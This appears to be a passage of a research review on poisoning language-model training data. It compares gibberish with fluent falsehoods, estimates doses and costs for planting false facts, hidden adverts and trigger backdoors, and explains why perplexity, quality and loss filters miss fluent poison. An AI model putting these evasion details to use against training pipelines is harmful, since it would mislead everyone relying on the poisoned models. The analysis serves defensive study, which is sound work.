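Grammar scores varied between models. With word reversal, the larger models kept much of their grammar once the words in their output were put back in order, and Scaria and colleagues take this as a sign that those models had learned the reversal rule. Accuracy at the lowest dose also varied, ranging from 19.6% to 51.2% in the Qwen2.5 family. The smallest Gemma 3 scored 38.7% in its base version but only 8.3% in its instruction-tuned version.

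With character reversal, most models scored below 5%, but two scored much higher at the lowest dose. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 47.0%, compared with 0.25% for its instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B scored 25.2%. Both scores fell sharply at higher doses.

These two models may not have been good at reversal. Scaria and colleagues also measured word overlap with the reference answers using METEOR, which gives credit for matching words, stems and synonyms. The Llama base model scored only 1.7 out of 100, lower than the 6.0 of the instruction-tuned version, which got almost nothing right. Perhaps the base model was still answering many questions in ordinary English. The scoring program would then have turned those answers into gibberish that shared no words with the reference but that Gemini could still decipher and mark as correct. When the dose rose to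 50%, the base model's overlap rose to 7.4 while its accuracy fell sharply, as one would expect if it had started to write backwards.

### Broken output and replaced content

Character reversal eliminated nearly all correct answers when it affected a quarter of the data, while models trained only on counterfactual answers still got about a quarter of the questions right. If any answer that stops being correct counts as shifted, these results contradict the claim that fluent poison shifts a model's answers more than crude poison.

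The claim is better supported if only answers that a user can read and might believe count as shifted. Counterfactual training, the fluent corruption, produced contradictory answers in the requested format about 70% of the time, with nearly perfect grammar. Character reversal, a crude corruption, produced almost no readable answers.

Broken output is also weak evidence of what a model has learned. The models trained on word reversal still got about 45% of the questions right once the words in their answers were put back in order, so much of their knowledge must have survived. The near-zero accuracy after character reversal could mean only that the models couldn't spell the right answers backwards. A better test would compare the probabilities that the damaged model gives to "Paris" and "Marseille" in ordinary text, but Scaria and colleagues scored only the models' written output.

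Fluent falsehoods can cause errors that nobody planted. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country, and trained matched copies on true statements. A fixed program then asked each model yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and used the replies to pick the capital from eight options. With the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training on false statements reduced correct picks by 22 points, from 56.5% to 34.4%, but raised picks of the planted capital by only 14 points, from 6.9% to 21.3%.

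The other 8 points went to cities that the false statements had never named as that country's capital. Some of the model's replies fitted Paris and others fitted Berlin, and this mixture can point to a third city. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost only 3.8 points of accuracy, and 3.1 of them went to the planted capital. Replacing content can therefore also cause some breakage, at least in very small models, though it looks nothing like reversed text.

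### Predictable corruption spread faster

Predictability fits the order in which the small models adopted the four corruptions better than fluency does. Reversal follows an exact rule and counterfactual answers follow a loose one (keep the form and contradict the details), while nothing in a question helps a model predict which irrelevant answer comes with it. Irrelevant answers are as fluent as counterfactual ones, since people or AI models wrote them as good answers to other questions, but the small models adopted them much more slowly, so fluency doesn't explain the order.

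The word-overlap scores make this easier to see. They also allow a fairer comparison than the averages above, which include base models for the reversals but not for the fluent corruptions. These are the average METEOR scores of the same 12 instruction-tuned models:

| Corruption | 25% dose | 75% dose | 100% dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character reversal, turned round | 4.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Word reversal, turned round | 20.2 | 22.4 | 22.0 |
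| Counterfactual answer | 28.5 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Irrelevant answer | 31.5 | 27.3 | 8.7 |

Even when three-quarters of the training answers were irrelevant, the models' outputs shared about as many words with the right answers as the counterfactual outputs did. The overlap fell sharply only when none of the training answers were relevant.

In a class project on arithmetic, three MIT students worked out how common random errors have to be before they displace the right answer. In Kang, Jiang and Miao, in *Attacking LLM’s Arithmetic Ability Through Data Poisoning*, the argument concerns a model that has fitted its training data perfectly and always gives the most probable answer. If a share $p$ of the answers comes at random from $N$ possibilities, the probabilities are

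$$P(\text{right}) = (1-p) + \frac{p}{N}, \qquad P(\text{any one wrong answer}) = \frac{p}{N}.$$

The relevant answer remains the most likely for every $p$ below 1. With 75% irrelevant answers drawn from about 11,000 others, the relevant answer would have a probability of 0.25 and each irrelevant one about 0.00007. Real models generate one token at a time and generalise between questions, so they don't follow this exactly, but it explains why full contamination had such a different effect from 75% contamination.

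The students tested the argument on Goat, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for arithmetic. They trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They used two kinds of wrong answer. For 1234 + 5678, which is 6912, a random wrong answer such as 7326 looks plausible, while joining the two numbers into 12345678 is obviously wrong. The random answers barely reduced accuracy, even at high poison rates. The joined numbers had little effect until they made up slightly more than half of the data, and then the model switched to them. They did more damage than the random answers, despite being easier to spot, because they followed a rule.

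They also corrupted only sums in which both numbers begin with 42, which make up one in 8,100 of the ordinary data. When poisoned sums made up 5% of the training set, wrong answers for this pattern outnumbered right ones by more than 400 to one. The model got most of these sums wrong but stayed accurate on others. The model has to be able to learn the rule, though. Another set of errors changed one digit of a sum when every digit being added was 6 or higher. The model never learned this rule reliably and just made mistakes more often.

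Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found a similar advantage for consistent errors in prose. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on texts that always changed the same detail in the same way, such as giving 1990 instead of 1993 as the year of Nvidia's founding. With 200 poisoned texts and 99 clean ones for each of them, the increase in wrong answers was 33% larger for well-known topics and 65% larger for obscure ones than with texts that had random errors in several places. Part of this advantage may come from testing the model on the detail that the consistent texts always change, since scattered errors can miss it. But the increase was also larger, by 25% for well-known topics and 53% for obscure ones, than with texts that combined the targeted error with other errors around it. These results support the role of consistency, but they don't compare crude with fluent poison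 because all of the texts were fluent. The model was also larger than any that Scaria and colleagues used.

### Why a quarter of the data reversed nearly every answer

Predictability does not explain why nearly every output was reversed when only 25% of the answers were, and the rest were normal. Nothing in the question indicated which kind to expect, so a model that followed the majority would have answered normally, as Goat did until more than half of its training sums were wrong.

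The scoring program could in principle have caused this by reversing normal answers so that they looked scrambled, but for word reversal the overlap scores are evidence against that. After reversal, pairs of neighbouring words often matched the reference answers in the right order, which would be rare if most outputs had already been normal.

The full stop is a more likely cause. Reversing an answer usually moves its final punctuation mark to the front, so most reversed answers begin with the same token, while normal answers begin with many different words. If 90% of reversed answers start with a full stop, then at a dose of 25% the full stop has a probability of 0.225 as the first token. Normal answers have a combined probability of 0.75, so the full stop is the most probable first token unless a single word opens at least 30% of them. A model that always picks the most probable token would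 start with the full stop and then continue backwards, because answers that start with a full stop in its training data continue that way.

This is only a guess, and Scaria and colleagues didn't test it. If it is right, how quickly reversal took over depends partly on punctuation and on how the model selects its tokens, and crude corruption without a common first token, such as random misspellings, might spread much more slowly. The effect could also shrink sharply at doses below 25%. At a dose of 10%, the full stop would have a probability of only 0.09, and a common opening such as "The" could easily be more likely.

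### The missing clean-trained model

Scaria and colleagues compared their corrupted models with the original instruction-tuned ones, which had received no further training. They didn't fine-tune a model on the 11,265 clean examples, so their results don't separate the effect of bad data from the effect of additional training.

The measured harm from false training data can depend heavily on which model is used for comparison. Tian and Rizoiu trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on false statements about capitals and tested it on 14,042 multiple-choice questions covering many subjects. Its accuracy was 4.4 points lower than the original model's, but only 0.3 points lower than that of a copy trained on matching true statements. For a separate falsehood about the spleen, the gaps were 8.0 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from the further training itself, whether the new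 statements were true or false.

The similarity scores in the small-model experiment suggest that further training had an effect there too. The original instruction-tuned models averaged 0.76, while models trained with a quarter of the answers counterfactual or irrelevant scored slightly higher, at 0.78–0.79. The wrong answers are unlikely to have caused the increase. The poisoned models had probably learned the length and style of the training answers, which brought their outputs closer to the references.

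Comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean data would hardly change the conclusion about character reversal, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reduce accuracy to zero. The comparison matters more for small differences at low doses, and for any claim that models "resisted" fluent corruption.

### Few other comparisons

Few other experiments, even informal pilots, compare crude corruption with fluent misinformation in small models. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a forum post, compares a model trained on false facts with one trained on neutral dialogue. The false facts made the model's probabilities for unrelated true and false statements less clearly separated, but the comparison did not include a model trained on crudely corrupted data. Anthropic and two British institutes trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish in response to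 a trigger, but did not run a matching test with fluent falsehoods.

So far, the comparison rests on one experiment, which corrupted only the answers and didn't test any filter on the training data. A practical attack might also have to work with far fewer poisoned examples. Even at the lowest dose, Scaria and colleagues corrupted about 2,800 answers, spread over every subject in the training set.

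## How much plausible false text it takes to change answers

Other researchers have tested far smaller amounts of plausible false text than Scaria and colleagues did, down to one token in every 100,000. Hardly any of them trained a matching model on crude corruption, so their results show how little fluent misinformation it can take to change a model's answers, but not whether the same amount of gibberish would have a larger or smaller effect.

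### A corpus about nothing but the test facts

Churina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters only on passages about 52 well-known facts. After about 12,000 training steps, the models answered questions about each fact in several formats. Each answer was correct, gave the planted falsehood, or was ambiguous, meaning it matched neither.

| Share of passages that were false | Answers that gave the planted falsehood |
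|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7B model |

The abstract overstates the effect of a 50% poison rate. It says that rates of 50–100% flip more than 55% of answers, but the detailed results show this only at rates of 90% and above.

Planted answers rose roughly in proportion to the share of false text in the training data. At 10%, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% planted, 64% correct and 28% ambiguous answers. Excluding the ambiguous ones, 11% of its answers were planted, close to the share in its training data. At 50%, the same calculation gives 36% to 51% across the four models. The models therefore came close to repeating the frequencies in their latest training data, even though pre-training had already exposed them to the right answers. These results show no sign of a safe dose, but Churina and colleagues tested none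 between zero and 10%.

Over the course of training, the share of wrong preferences changed less gradually, staying flat for long stretches and then jumping. When every passage was false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but their own settings give 1,024 tokens per step, or about a million in total (fewer if short passages left some of that space empty). The number of passages is clearer, because each step contains four. That makes 4,000 false passages, or about 77 for each fact.

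A full run at a poison rate of 10% contains slightly more than that, about 90 false passages per fact, yet it produced few planted answers, so the number of false passages alone doesn't determine the effect. The run also contained about 830 true passages per fact, which probably kept the number of planted answers low.

Some of the suddenness may come from how flips are counted. A belief counts as flipped only when $\Delta LL$ crosses zero, so the count can hide earlier movement, as Tian and Rizoiu found. With 1,000 false statements per country, all eight of their models, from 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, preferred the planted capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. With 500, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

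In the smaller model, those 15 cases had nearly flipped too. In a copy trained on true statements, the log-probability per token of the false capital was 18.4 below that of the true one. In the poisoned model, it was 0.15 below, which makes the false capital 86% as likely per token as the true one. A test that only checked which capital the model rated more likely would have recorded no effect.

The two teams used some of the same models but needed different amounts of false text to change answers. Churina and colleagues saw answers first shift after about 77 false passages per fact, while Tian and Rizoiu found that models still gave nearly half of the capitals correctly after 500 false statements. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a passage can repeat its claim several times and Tian and Rizoiu placed their statements in a larger corpus.

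### Damage that true statements also caused

Churina and colleagues also report that poisoning severely damaged commonsense reasoning, measured with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. But their control experiment points to another cause. The score of the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.529 to averages of 0.37–0.41 at the four poison rates, a loss of 0.12–0.16. When they trained the same model only on true passages, it lost about as much, 0.15–0.17 by the later checkpoints, though they call this loss modest.

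Narrow, repetitive training is therefore the more likely cause, at least at this size. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more, but it had no control trained on true passages. Narrow training may also explain why some poisoned models broke down when Churina and colleagues asked them to justify their answers. Early in training, a model would explain that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later, one that named Marseille as the capital of France went on to ask for tips about neighbourhoods and bouillabaisse, in the style of a travel forum. Another repeated that 5 × 6 = 25. Training on fluent false text can apparently also lead to unreadable output if it goes on long enough.

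### One token in 100,000

A share of 0.001% sounds negligible, but in a corpus of 100 billion tokens it amounts to

$$100{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

or 2,000 web pages of 500 tokens each.

This is the smallest dose at which Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found a significant increase in harmful medical text. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, points out that clinical researchers often build on shared pre-trained models because training is expensive. One poisoned model could therefore end up in many hospital tools.

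Alber and colleagues trained their models from scratch on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and mixed in false medical articles written by GPT-3.5. Their first models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, 0.5% or 1% of which came from the false articles. These percentages are shares of all training tokens, according to the paper's supplement. TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on the targeted topic, which would be a far smaller amount. The poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects that the false articles hadn't targeted.

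These doses required repeating the same articles. Each medical field had 50,000 false articles averaging 600 tokens, or 30 million tokens in all. A 0.5% dose is about 157 million tokens, so if the false articles all came from one field, the training data would have included each of them about five times, or about ten times at 1%.

The 0.001% result comes from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 104.7 billion tokens, including false articles about vaccines. The team prompted the model with plain openings, such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine, and judged its continuations by hand. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the team's finding that harmful content increased by 4.8%.

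The news reports leave out the clean model's rate, which is needed to interpret the 4.8% increase in harmful answers, but we can estimate it roughly from the other numbers. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information. If 4.8% were a relative increase, the clean model's rate would have been about 6.8%. The team would have had to read more than 30,000 passages from each model to show that such a small difference was significant, and they read hundreds. The increase is therefore almost certainly 4.8 percentage points, from about 2.5% to just over 7%.

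With 100 to 200 passages per model, an increase of this size would give a p-value near the 0.038 that the physician Carew reports in a summary. That is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. More than nine in ten passages were still harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the subtitle of Tangermann's article that "the whole thing becomes compromised".

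Writing the 2,000 vaccine articles cost about five dollars. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and less than $100. At 500 tokens each, those articles would total 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. The estimate assumes that a larger corpus needs proportionally more poisoned text, which experiments with fixed numbers of poisoned documents have since put in doubt. It also covers only the writing, not the work of getting the articles into somebody's training data. The team poisoned only small models that it had trained itself, although NYU Langone, its own institution, writes that the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

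### Planting preferences and false facts during pre-training

Companies usually train a model further to turn it into a chatbot before releasing it, and this later training might remove what an attacker planted during pre-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1%.

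The planted claims were comparisons. Fifty favoured one product over a competitor, such as HP printers over Epson, and 50 were false, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers. Forty went into the training data as short conversations, and the other ten served as the test. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers, and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation.

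After both stages, the poisoned models still favored the planted claim more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One of the 7-billion-parameter models generated text saying that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both. Texas is actually more than one and a half times as large. The effect didn't clearly grow or shrink with model size. The test was easy to fail, though, because a planted claim counted as successful if the model gave it even slightly more probability than the opposite claim.

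The dose was also larger than 0.1% suggests, at 100 million tokens. If Zhang and colleagues divided these evenly among all 100 comparisons, each got about a million, as much text as the entire vaccine attack used at 0.001%. Since the 4,000 conversations were short, Zhang and colleagues must have repeated each of them hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens. The models had also trained on only about 5% of the data that a full run of this type would use, and scored lower on general benchmarks than fully trained models. They may have learned the true facts less thoroughly than a commercial model would.

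The same paper is often cited for the claim that 0.001% is enough to poison a model permanently. That result is for a backdoor that makes the model respond to a trigger with random characters. Zhang and colleagues tested this backdoor at low doses because it was their most potent attack, and they didn't try to plant false facts at rates below 0.1%.

### Facts with little text behind them

If true passages protect a fact, an attacker should need less poisoned text to change a model's answers about facts that are rarely mentioned. Peng and colleagues tested this by pairing well-known topics with obscure ones from the same field, such as Nvidia with the smaller chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor. They judged fame by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 poisoned texts, its error rate on the altered details rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known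 topics and 53.6 for obscure ones.

They then diluted the poison with 49 or 99 clean texts for every false one, and say their findings are robust to this. Obscure topics did remain more vulnerable. But the charts for the 99-to-1 mixture only go up to about 20% for well-known topics and 35% for obscure ones, so the clean text must have weakened the attack considerably. That text came from WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, and most of it presumably had nothing to do with the poisoned facts, so even unrelated text offered some protection in this experiment.

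Peng and colleagues suggest that a well-known fact is harder to change partly because the model has linked it to many others. In support, they found that adding false texts about AMD to those about Nvidia produced 26% more errors about Nvidia than poisoning Nvidia alone. Adding false texts about an unrelated subject, such as pandas, made less difference. They found no such effect for obscure topics. These results fit the guess, based on Krestnikov's experiments with cross-checks, that a lie about a well-connected fact is harder to teach.

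Churina and colleagues report the opposite pattern. In their models, concrete and frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones. The two results may not conflict. All 52 facts were general knowledge, so none was as obscure as the history of Lattice Semiconductor. Churina and colleagues also measured changes in log-probability, which can fall further for a fact that a model knows very well, and a large fall does not necessarily mean a high error rate.

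A claim about something that doesn't exist has no true text to compete with. In an early informal demonstration, *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, the blogger vgel fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 (2019) on 51,760 ordinary questions with answers, plus copies of one question about hacking a neighbour's wifi, whose answer recommended a fictional app. Ten copies didn't work consistently, but with 100 copies, about 0.2% of the data, the model recommended the app when asked that question.

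GPT-2 also recommended the app to someone who asked how to rob a shop and to someone who wanted a flight to New York. It had apparently learned a stock reply more than a fact about the app. vgel published only sample conversations, not a scored test, so we can't tell how often this happened or exactly how many copies, between 10 and 100, it took to change the answers.

### Later training on other subjects

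The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived two further stages of training, but neither stage was designed to correct them. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned Qwen models for another 2,048 updates on text that left out the affected countries, and the number of answers that began with the planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals did suppress the false answers.

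Alber and colleagues tried three remedies, and none significantly reduced harmful text. They instructed the model with a poison rate of 0.001% to stick to evidence-based medicine, and they added relevant research abstracts to its prompts. They also fine-tuned a model with a poison rate of 0.1% on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these models had learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies had little chance of working.

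The test was also weak, because the poison at 0.001% had produced a barely detectable increase. With a similar number of passages, a remedy could have removed half of that increase without the team noticing. The results show that none of the remedies worked dramatically, but some may still have helped.

### Why the rates don't fit on one axis

The percentages in these results, from 0.001% to 100%, are shares of different things, and the researchers counted different outcomes, so the results don't belong on a single curve.

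| Experiment | Poison rate | Share of what | What counted as an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | 10–100% | Passages about 52 facts | The planted wrong answer |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfire posts | 1.76% | Tokens in a short further training run | A claim of arson arrests in a free answer |
| Peng and colleagues, diluted | 1–2% | Fine-tuning texts | Any wrong answer about the altered detail |
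| vgel | 0.2% | Fine-tuning questions with answers | The planted answer in sample conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% | All pre-training tokens | More probability for the planted claim than for its opposite |
| Alber and colleagues | 0.001–1% | All pre-training tokens | A harmful passage, as judged by human readers |

Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on real Facebook posts that blamed Australia's 2019–20 bushfires on arsonists and claimed more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, the claim about arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson.

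The false bushfire posts made up 1.76% of the training data, more than a thousand times the rate in the vaccine attack. But the training run was only 256,000 tokens long, so the posts came to about 4,500 tokens, less than 0.5% of the million tokens used in the vaccine attack.

It might be better to measure false text as a share of the text on the same subject. TechSpot reports that the 60 medical topics in the original design appear in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents, or an average of at least 0.075% per topic. For a topic that common, false articles amounting to 0.001% of the corpus would make up at most about 1.3% of the documents that mention it, assuming documents of similar length. This figure is rough, and vaccines may be more common than the average topic, but it suggests that the lowest dose used by Churina and colleagues was perhaps eight times that of the vaccine attack, rather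 than ten thousand times.

Even with a common denominator, the outcomes would differ. The vaccine attack left most passages harmless, while the capitals experiment changed almost every direct answer. But a passage that begins "vaccine safety" can continue in many harmless ways, whereas a comparison between Paris and Berlin has only two outcomes. The timing also differed, because the Alber and Zhang teams mixed the falsehoods into pre-training from the start, while the other researchers poisoned models that had already finished pre-training.

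The shape of a dose–response curve can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it had become more self-interested or more willing to help with dangerous requests. When the model reasoned step by step, its behaviour seemed unaffected until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the share grew. A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would therefore have reported a threshold that doesn't appear with reasoning off. Kaplan measured attitudes rather than factual beliefs.

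The only truly crude poison in these experiments is the random characters that Zhang and colleagues used in their backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they made some models answer with gibberish up to 100% of the time, but only after the trigger, so this figure can't be compared with the results for false claims, which needed no trigger.

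## Finding poisoned text before training

A developer would have to find 2,000 pages in a corpus of 100 billion tokens to remove the false vaccine articles from the 0.001% attack. Nobody can read that much text, so developers have to rely on automatic filters. Most filters measure a document's style or compare it with other documents, and few test whether its claims are true.

### Perplexity filters and a single false word

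A perplexity filter runs an existing language model over each document and discards the document if its perplexity is above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using text they trust. If they set it at the 95th percentile of perplexity for clean documents, the filter has a false positive rate of 5%.

Reversed text should fail this test easily, because almost every token surprises a model that hasn't trained on reversed text. A false fact may surprise it only once. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Marseille" a probability of 0.01 in the same place. If the other tokens stay equally predictable, swapping the two names multiplies the perplexity of a text with $T$ tokens by

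$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.01}\right)^{1/T} = 80^{1/T}.$$

If one token's probability falls by a factor of 80, perplexity rises by about 25% in a 20-token sentence but by less than 1% in a 500-token page. If every token's probability fell by that factor, as it might in reversed text, perplexity would rise 80-fold at any length.

Even a 25% difference in perplexity is small compared with the ordinary variation between clean texts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a median perplexity of about 25 for clean exam questions and 233 for clean tweets.

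He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, measured how much different kinds of tampering raise the perplexity of the same short texts, such as film reviews and news items. They changed at most five words, characters or tokens per text. Averaged over five datasets, swapping words for near-synonyms multiplied perplexity by about 2.3, changing characters by about 10, and appending irrelevant tokens by about 19. The texts served as examples in prompts, not as training data, but a filter would compute the same scores for them if they were training data.

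Well-written poison can even have lower perplexity than clean text. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted hidden adverts in training answers. In one example of the result, a model summarises a complaint about broken glass and then recommends a fictional shop. The biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for the benign answers in the training set, so a perplexity threshold would tend to remove benign answers first. Part of the gap may exist because a language model wrote the biased answers, and such text tends to be predictable to other language models.

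*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports the same pattern for backdoor poison in three datasets. At a false positive rate below 5%, a perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two, which is less than deleting 5% of the examples at random would have caught.

Unusually low perplexity can also be a sign of poisoning, as the same paper acknowledges. The paper measures separation with AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 means that the score is useless. For the tweets the AUROC was 0.098, so the clean example had the higher perplexity in about 90% of pairs, and a filter that flagged unusually predictable tweets would have worked well. But a developer would have to know in advance whether to look for high or low perplexity, and a web crawl contains a lot of harmless boilerplate and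 AI-written text that also has low perplexity.

Perplexity filters did better in a recent experiment. Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *BhashaGuard*, planted backdoors in models that classify Hindi text, using either a rare word or an added innocuous sentence as the trigger. They then removed training examples whose perplexity was above the 95th percentile for clean text and retrained the models. Averaged over models and datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 53% to 23–31% for the word and from 62% to 26–42% for the sentence, depending on which language model computed the perplexity.

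The filter's effect is hard to explain, because Layek and colleagues had accepted only poison that raised a text's perplexity by at most 2.5 points. The average rise was 0.6 for the trigger word and 1.2 for the trigger sentence, so few texts should cross the threshold. The results include the fall in attack success but not the share of poison that the filter removed, which would show whether the filter caused the fall. Three pairs of supposedly different experiments also have identical success rates and accuracies to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Even if the result is correct, it concerns triggers in classifiers and not false statements.

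Crude poison doesn't always stand out either, because clean data can be strange too. In an early test, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, added 50 poisoned examples to a set of film reviews, many of them as clumsy as "J flows brilliant is great". They ranked the training examples by perplexity and found only 18 of the 50 in the top 9% (622 examples). A random sample of that size would have contained four or five, so the ranking helped, but many contorted sentences in the genuine reviews scored just as high.

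### The arithmetic of rare poison

Even an effective filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. In a corpus of 1 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with a 5% false positive rate flags about 50,000 clean documents, whatever the poison looks like.

| | Gibberish | Fluent poison that scores like clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents caught | Nearly all 250 | About 12 |
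| Poisoned documents left | Few or none | About 238 |
| Clean documents flagged | About 50,000 | About 50,000 |
| Share of flagged documents that are poisoned | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 4,000 |

This can be worthwhile for gibberish. The developer removes the poison and loses 5% of the clean text, which may not matter if there is plenty more. The developer can also set a much higher threshold, since gibberish scores far outside the normal range. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag only about 1,000 clean documents and could still catch nearly all the gibberish.

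For the fluent poison, the filter does no better than deleting documents at random. If the poison scores below typical clean text, as the hidden adverts did, the filter may remove only clean documents, which raises the poison rate slightly, from 0.025% to 0.026%. Human review of the flagged documents doesn't solve this. Reading 50,000 flagged documents at one minute each would take more than 800 hours, and the reviewers would see only about 12 of the 250 poisoned ones.

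### Quality classifiers

Developers often select pre-training text with a quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad pages to score new ones. They keep the pages that score above a threshold. Many developers already run such a filter, so any poison it removes requires no extra work.

A quality classifier seems able to detect poisoned text made of mostly unrelated words. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tests a way for dataset owners to find out whether somebody trained a model on their data. Bouaziz and colleagues crafted sequences of mostly unrelated words that taught models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters a secret response, although the response never appeared in the training data. NVIDIA's quality classifier rated every sequence as low quality. The paper doesn't report how much clean text received the same rating, so the false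 positive rate is unknown.

They also report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the sequences, measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is probably the logarithm of the perplexity, since a perplexity of 8.6 would make a jumble of words about as predictable as the polished adverts of Chaudhari and colleagues. Some researchers, including He and colleagues, call the logarithm perplexity too. If so, the actual perplexity is $e^{8.6}$, or about 5,400, which is plausible for near-random words.

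Filters are less effective against faulty text that reads well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested them on Poison Fountain, a supply of deliberately faulty text that opponents of AI offer to web crawlers. The quality classifier from DCLM-baseline, a well-known training corpus, scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

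A filter with these pass rates would concentrate the poison. If 250 of a million pages came from Poison Fountain, about 107 would survive, along with roughly 112,000 ordinary pages. The number of poisoned pages would fall by more than half, but their share of the corpus would nearly quadruple, from 0.025% to 0.095%. Whether the number or the share matters more depends on the attack.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* also compared published poisoned datasets with clean versions of the same material, including product-style reviews with a rare trigger word and training data for code completion. Whole filtering pipelines and individual filters let through the poisoned and clean versions at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. The rare word lowered the share of reviews that got through by 3.4 points, entirely because of a perplexity filter. The published pipelines leave out this filter, although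 it is the one most likely to catch crude tampering.

### Flagging examples with a high loss

Perplexity filters usually score a whole text, which dilutes the effect of a single false word. With fine-tuning data, a developer can instead score only the answer, given the question, and remove the examples with the highest loss. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the one-word answer "Marseille" for the question "What is the capital of France?", the answer's loss is 4.6. "Paris", with a probability of 0.8, has a loss of 0.2.

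In 2023, researchers tested filtering by loss on a 3-billion-parameter model that they were training to label texts as positive or negative. They had added 100 poisoned examples, which labeled negative statements about James Bond as positive. After two passes through the data, they ranked all examples by loss and removed the 6.3% with the highest loss, which included half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest reduced the model's error rate on negative texts about James Bond from about 93% to 35%, but also lowered its ordinary accuracy by 3 points.

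Removing half of the poison would have required discarding 22.4% of the data when using a model that had not yet started fine-tuning. After six passes of fine-tuning, the figure was 53.2%, worse than deleting examples at random, because by then the model had learned the poisoned labels.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* repeated the method with different poison, also after two passes, and it failed on all three datasets. The AUROC was 0.029 on one and 0.000 on the other two, where practically every poisoned answer had a lower loss than every clean one. The model had already learned the planted pattern better than the real task.

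This fits Krestnikov's results, because a model can learn to predict errors that follow a rule. A high-loss filter that runs during training should therefore catch scattered errors and miss consistent ones. Scoring text with the original model, before poisoned training, is a safer way to detect false facts that contradict what the model learned earlier. But this will also flag real news and corrections of the model's own mistakes, which are often the reason for the further training.

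### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes documents that repeat one another. Finding exact copies is cheap. To find near-copies, a program breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words and measures how many runs two documents share:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs, and the program treats the documents as duplicates if $J$ is high enough. "The capital of France is Marseille" and "Marseille is the French capital" make the same claim but share no run of three words, so $J$ is zero.

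Removing duplicate text can greatly weaken an attack that relies on copies. It would have reduced vgel's 100 copies of a question about a fictional app to one, when even ten hadn't worked reliably. In the medical experiment with a poison rate of 0.5%, it would probably have cut the rate to about 0.1%.

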